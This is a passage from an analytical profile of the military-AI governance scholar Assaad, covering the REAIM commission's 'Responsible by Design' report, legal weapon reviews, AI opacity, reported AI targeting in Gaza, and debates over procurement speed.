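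Some critics think even this policy is too restrictive. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* warns that fixed requirements and strict traceability will hold back newer electronic warfare systems and make it harder to work with the US Army, which is moving to continuous updates. In electronic warfare, each side tries to detect, jam or deceive the other's radars and radios. Newer systems adapt their behaviour to the signals they receive, so nobody can specify every response in advance.

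Assaad and her co-editors ask whether the arms race is as critical and inevitable as people say and, if it is, what it permits Australia to do. They also ask who will be harmed by taking more risk, and answer that in war it is too often the innocent. They accept that Australia faces hard trade-offs, but say the contributors do not treat security pressures as a reason to abandon safety, legal or moral concerns.

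Their point about who bears the harm is strong, because the organisation that gains from speed is often not the one that suffers from a mistake. Their doubts about the arms race are less useful to a minister who has to decide what to buy. Delay can also lead to deaths if it leaves soldiers or civilians without a defence that works, and they say little in the introduction about how to weigh that risk.

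The two sides may disagree less than it seems. The article on electronic warfare proposes basing accountability on rigorous testing and well-organised human supervision instead of on predicting exactly what a system will do, and it doesn't call for an end to safeguards. Adapting quickly is also different from buying quickly, since a force can't correct a fault it hasn't noticed. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. That would take staff time but help the force adapt.

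The harder conflict is over safeguards that deliberately slow decisions. Turillazzi, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, wants "decision advantage with brakes" but not slower adoption. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* proposes thresholds that slow AI-assisted decisions at key points where a conflict might escalate. It notes that the government's 2026 investment plan sets aside A$12 billion to A$15 billion for uncrewed systems alone.

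This seems the most workable approach, as long as the thresholds depend on what is at stake. A system that jams an incoming missile's radar has only seconds to respond, so a compulsory pause would defeat its purpose. Acting on a recommendation to strike a building can often wait, and a mistaken strike can't be undone.

The officer also needs to be able to use a pause to check the software's recommendation. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* (2026) reports that Defence's chief data officer and AI strategist describe AI as an aid to commanders who remain accountable for the outcome. But *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the US policy institute IAPS, warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets even where a human is formally in control. An officer who has ten extra minutes but can see only the recommendation is hardly better placed to catch such an error. The officer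 would also need the underlying images or messages, evidence of how reliable the system has been in similar cases, and the authority to refuse.

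## International advisory roles, public commentary and present position

### A global commission on military AI

In 2023 the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first REAIM summit, which it hosted in The Hague. The commission's role was to advise governments, armed forces and companies. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies served as its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, which had 17 other members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. From July 2024 it met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe.

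Assaad was one of 31 people in its expert advisory group, as were Hepworth and Dorsey. According to HCSS, the chair and commissioners took sole responsibility for the final report. They thanked Assaad, Dorsey and the technology specialist Ariel Conn for "sustained input through textual reviews and technical consultations" during the drafting. Assaad therefore seems to have done more than most of the group, but nobody has identified a passage or recommendation as hers.

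While the work was under way, she told Hammond-Errey that the engineers, lawyers, policymakers and political scientists involved had energetic discussions about what to focus on. The topics ranged from AI that takes life to AI in military education. She expected it to be hard to fit all this into one report that still had a point of view.

The commissioners published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. Its central idea is that developers and armed forces should address law and ethics from the earliest stage of a system's life. For example, the buyer of a targeting tool would decide at the start what an officer must be able to check, and the developer would then have to build and test that feature.

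The commissioners made five main recommendations. States should base military AI on international law and ethical principles, and specify which uses are unlawful. They should agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each state should have policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life, with proper training and rigorous testing. The commissioners also wanted a permanent international dialogue, perhaps built on a yearly REAIM meeting, and a network of experts to help states that need more knowledge or capacity.

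The nuclear recommendation is the most specific but not quite consistent. The commissioners asked for a binding agreement but also allowed states to make the commitment through national policy declarations, which a later government can usually withdraw.

States at the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, took note of the report in their outcome document, which the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. In diplomatic language, taking note implies neither approval nor disapproval. Only 39 states endorsed the document, while 58 had endorsed the first summit's and 63 the second's.

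Assaad wrote about the summit in *Artificial Urgency*, an article for Just Security, a US publication on law and security. China, Russia, Israel and the United States had all declined to endorse the document. She linked this to its more detailed commitments, while acknowledging that no state had officially explained its decision. Those commitments may be part of the reason, but Russia and Israel had not endorsed the much vaguer 2023 document either, and the United States had changed government since endorsing the 2024 one.

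### Posts, advisory roles and a podcast

None of Assaad's current roles has a published start date, though dated documents narrow down some of them. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper by Assaad and Dorsey dated 24 November 2025, still described her as a senior lecturer. By November 2026 the Australian National University listed her as an associate professor. The university probably promoted her between those dates, unless the paper carried an old biography.

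From February to May 2026 she ran a group project course for engineering students. According to the Australian National University, each team takes a problem from an outside client, turns it into requirements and measures of performance, compares possible designs, builds one and tests it against those measures. Tutors and other students review the work at three points, starting in week 3, when a team can still change direction easily. The course teaches, on a small scale, the systems engineering that Assaad thinks developers of military AI too often skip.

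She is also a fellow in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. She joined after serving in the commission's expert group, so probably after September 2025. UNIDIR describes her current focus as autonomy and AI in military systems but lists no particular projects. Its report *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) summarises five regional consultations it held for the governments behind the 2026 summit, but there is no sign that Assaad worked on them.

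ANU and UNIDIR both call Assaad an ambassador for "Responsible by Design", an initiative run by Article 36 Legal to bring legal questions into the design of weapons. The organisation is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law.

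That name is probably a mistake. Article 36 Legal launched the initiative in June 2025 as "Lawful by Design", which is also the name in Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop*. The name in the profiles may come from confusion with the commission's report, or the organisers may have renamed the initiative. The initiative asks defence companies to commit voluntarily to considering the law during design. It also encourages governments to include legal reviews in their tender documents, so that bidders must show that forces could use their products lawfully. Neither profile explains what an ambassador does.

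ANU and UNIDIR also list Assaad as the technical expert on an "independent advisory board on legal reviews", but neither says who runs the board or which reviews it advises on. Her paper with Dorsey shows why such a board might want an engineer. A legal review covers a system's expected use, but people can easily put software to other uses. Project Maven began as a US military tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting, which the original assessment might not have covered.

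Assaad and Dorsey also argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough, because machine-learning models are "inherently dynamic" and can change in service. This is true of some models, but many stay fixed until the developer releases an update. Lawyers could approve one version and review the next, if someone with technical knowledge told them which changes mattered.

Only UNIDIR lists Assaad as a trustee of the World Police Summit, an annual policing conference in Dubai. Her ANU profile does not mention the role, so it is the least well supported of her current positions.

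Since 2025 Assaad has also hosted a podcast, *Responsible Bytes*, in which she interviews one guest per episode for about 40 to 50 minutes. It had 17 episodes by late March 2026, according to its listing on a podcast-tracking site. Topics include nuclear deterrence, the law of targeting, fashion and the future of voice acting. At least five guests worked on the commission or its report, and another was Damian Copeland, a director of Article 36 Legal. The guests know their subjects well, but few of them build the systems they discuss.

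### Is AI too opaque to regulate?

Assaad told Hammond-Errey that people at international meetings often say nobody knows how AI systems work, so nobody can regulate them. She and other technical experts reply that the systems are less opaque than people make them seem, and explain how rules could work. She thinks presenting AI as mysterious helps to sell it and gives people an excuse to delay regulation.

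In the same interview, however, she said that most AI systems are "quite opaque", and that faults are hard to trace because the parts of a large program interact. These views are compatible if she means that opacity makes the systems dangerous without making rules impossible.

The reason a system is opaque also matters. If a company keeps the design secret, a law can require disclosure. If the parts of a program are tangled together, an investigation may be slow but can still succeed, as it did after the air traffic control failure in Britain. Another of her examples, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, was even easier to diagnose. The security company withdrew its faulty update within two hours, although repairing the millions of computers that had crashed took much longer.

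Neural networks are a harder case. A network turns an image into an answer through millions or billions of calculations, using numbers set during training. A developer who has every number can repeat the calculation exactly and still not know why the network mistook a truck for a missile launcher. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats decisions that are hard to interpret as a technical feature of military AI, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) presents this opacity as a real problem for legal judgement. Assaad accepted that some systems are black boxes in this sense, but "some" probably understates how common they are.

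Assaad is right that opacity is a poor reason for having no rules, since regulators can oversee an AI system without fully understanding how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, because experience had shown which doses were reasonably safe. A regulator could demand a measured error rate for each use of an AI system, require records of its outputs, and forbid uses that have not been adequately tested.

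Testing is less reassuring in war. Assaad and Dorsey say it is almost impossible to assemble data that capture everything about a battlefield, and that simulations can't fully reproduce one. They conclude that black-box models whose reasoning nobody can question are "ill-suited for military decision-making". This position is stricter than the one in the interview because it makes opacity a reason to reject a system. It could also exclude many of the neural networks that armed forces want for recognising objects. Assaad and Dorsey don't settle whether very good test results could make up for a missing explanation.

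Assaad also thinks rules should depend on context. In medicine, she said, nobody could install an opaque system and ignore the need to regulate it. She called the military a greyer area because it is itself secretive, even though the consequences there can be catastrophic.

Assaad's remark that using AI to improve a drone's flight path is "not problematic" suggests a better dividing line. Planning a route and choosing a target are both military uses of AI, but a mistake in choosing a target is far more likely to kill the wrong person.

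### Civilian deaths in Gaza

Assaad's main example of harm from military AI is the war in Gaza. She told Hammond-Errey in 2025 that AI systems had increased the rate of civilian casualties because they were inaccurate and the people using them accepted the errors. She added that there was no actual evidence "other than what is reported".

In the best-known report, published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, sources described a system called Lavender that had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. They said officers often spent only seconds on each name, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this account, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

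Outsiders have few ways to settle the dispute. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, the researcher Brianna Rosen said the public did not even know which AI systems Israel used for targeting or how it had developed them.

If the reporting is right, inaccuracy is only one way software could have raised the number of deaths. Suppose analysts find 10 targets a week and software raises that to 100. If each strike kills two bystanders, civilian deaths rise from 20 to 200 a week even if the software never picks the wrong person. Better accuracy wouldn't prevent those deaths, which depend on how many strikes commanders order and how many bystanders they are prepared to kill.

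Assaad's later accounts give more weight to this. She and Dorsey described inaccuracy as part of the cause. They thought Lavender and another system, Gospel, could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the problem was less their design than the great speed and volume at which the military used them. In *Artificial Urgency* she added that AI was not the only cause, and that Israel's long-standing approach to intelligence and targeting also played a critical role. This is more convincing than her original claim, but she does not estimate how the same army would have fought without AI, which is necessary to say how many deaths AI caused.

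### Companies that drop their limits

In the 2025 interview, Assaad was also concerned that the public and the armed forces increasingly use technology from the same companies. She said most of these companies once had clauses ruling out harmful or military uses, but those clauses had disappeared, and no law had required the companies to keep them. She had already written about two cases for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. In November 2024 she wrote about Meta's decision to let military agencies use its AI models, and in February 2025 about Google's decision to drop its promise not to use AI for weapons.

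Some limits remained. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense (Villar 2026, *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*). But Dorsey (2026), writing with a former OpenAI employee in *Testing the Limits*, argues that such red lines set a low bar because they distract from the software companies are already building to help select and prioritise targets. The systems Assaad criticises in Gaza are of that kind, so Anthropic's refusal addresses only part of her concern. A military can also turn to another supplier when one company refuses.

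### The fear of falling behind

In Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, Assaad compared the AI plans that the US and China published in July 2025. The US plan aimed for "global dominance" through private investment, lighter regulation and exports of American AI. China's, published three days later, emphasised international cooperation and support for the Global South. Both countries wanted to build computing infrastructure quickly, and neither had a credible way of bridging their differences. She expected AI governance to split into rival blocs, and thought Taiwan would remain a dangerous point of tension because one company there makes 90% of the most advanced chips.

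In the same article she dismissed as unfounded the claim that regulation hinders innovation, and cited Uber as a company that succeeded by adapting to regulations. Uber is an odd example, since it entered many cities in defiance of their taxi rules and adapted later.

In January 2026 she wrote an article for The Conversation that described the US military's new AI strategy as "AI peacocking". She used the phrase again in *Artificial Urgency*, for loud public displays of AI adoption and leadership. According to Assaad, the strategy presents AI as the only way to make the US military more "lethal and efficient", and uses this to justify rapid adoption. Such displays, along with the industry's marketing, make other armed forces afraid of falling behind.

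The US military was also using AI in combat. Just Security later reported that during the 2026 Iran war, the Maven system helped direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. These figures measure the speed of AI-assisted targeting, but not how many targets were correct or how carefully anyone checked them, so they don't resolve Assaad's concerns about safety.

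Assaad advises against rushing procurement. Speakers at the 2026 summit had recommended greatly shortening the procedures to keep pace with AI. Assaad objected that armed forces need the procedures to verify technical integrity. A company can correct mistakes in an office program with an update, but a mistake in a weapon may kill someone before it is corrected. She defined technical integrity much as Australian defence engineers do, and probably uses the term in the same sense in her *Australian Army Journal* article with Hepworth.

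This is a good argument against skipping checks, though not against doing them faster. Assaad accepts that procurement could change. In a joint paper, she and Dorsey suggest saving time without losing safeguards by building legal and technical checks into planning, design, development and deployment, so that the buyer does not discover a basic problem only at the end.

She does not oppose adopting AI, either. She told Hammond-Errey that Australia's aversion to risk could make it miss benefits such as earlier diagnosis of rare diseases, and leave it dependent on foreign systems whose weaknesses others might know better. She wanted the country to invest in skills and public education, but was more hesitant about data centres because of their cost and their use of water and electricity. Investing in skills and education would reduce the dependence but not end it, because skilled Australians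 would still need somewhere to run their models.

Some of her remarks about what AI can do are already out of date as general descriptions. In 2025 she expected ChatGPT's first answer to be poor, and in February 2026 she described AI as "yet to deliver on its inflated promises". By December 2026 the best models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

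She had also said that the speed of improvement depended directly on the number of users. User numbers can't explain much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where developers can check many answers automatically and train models on the results. Her view that AI is not intelligent in the human sense is harder to test because, as she said, people don't agree on what intelligence means. Her case for careful military testing is largely unaffected, since a model that can prove a theorem may still mistake a truck for a missile launcher in bad light.
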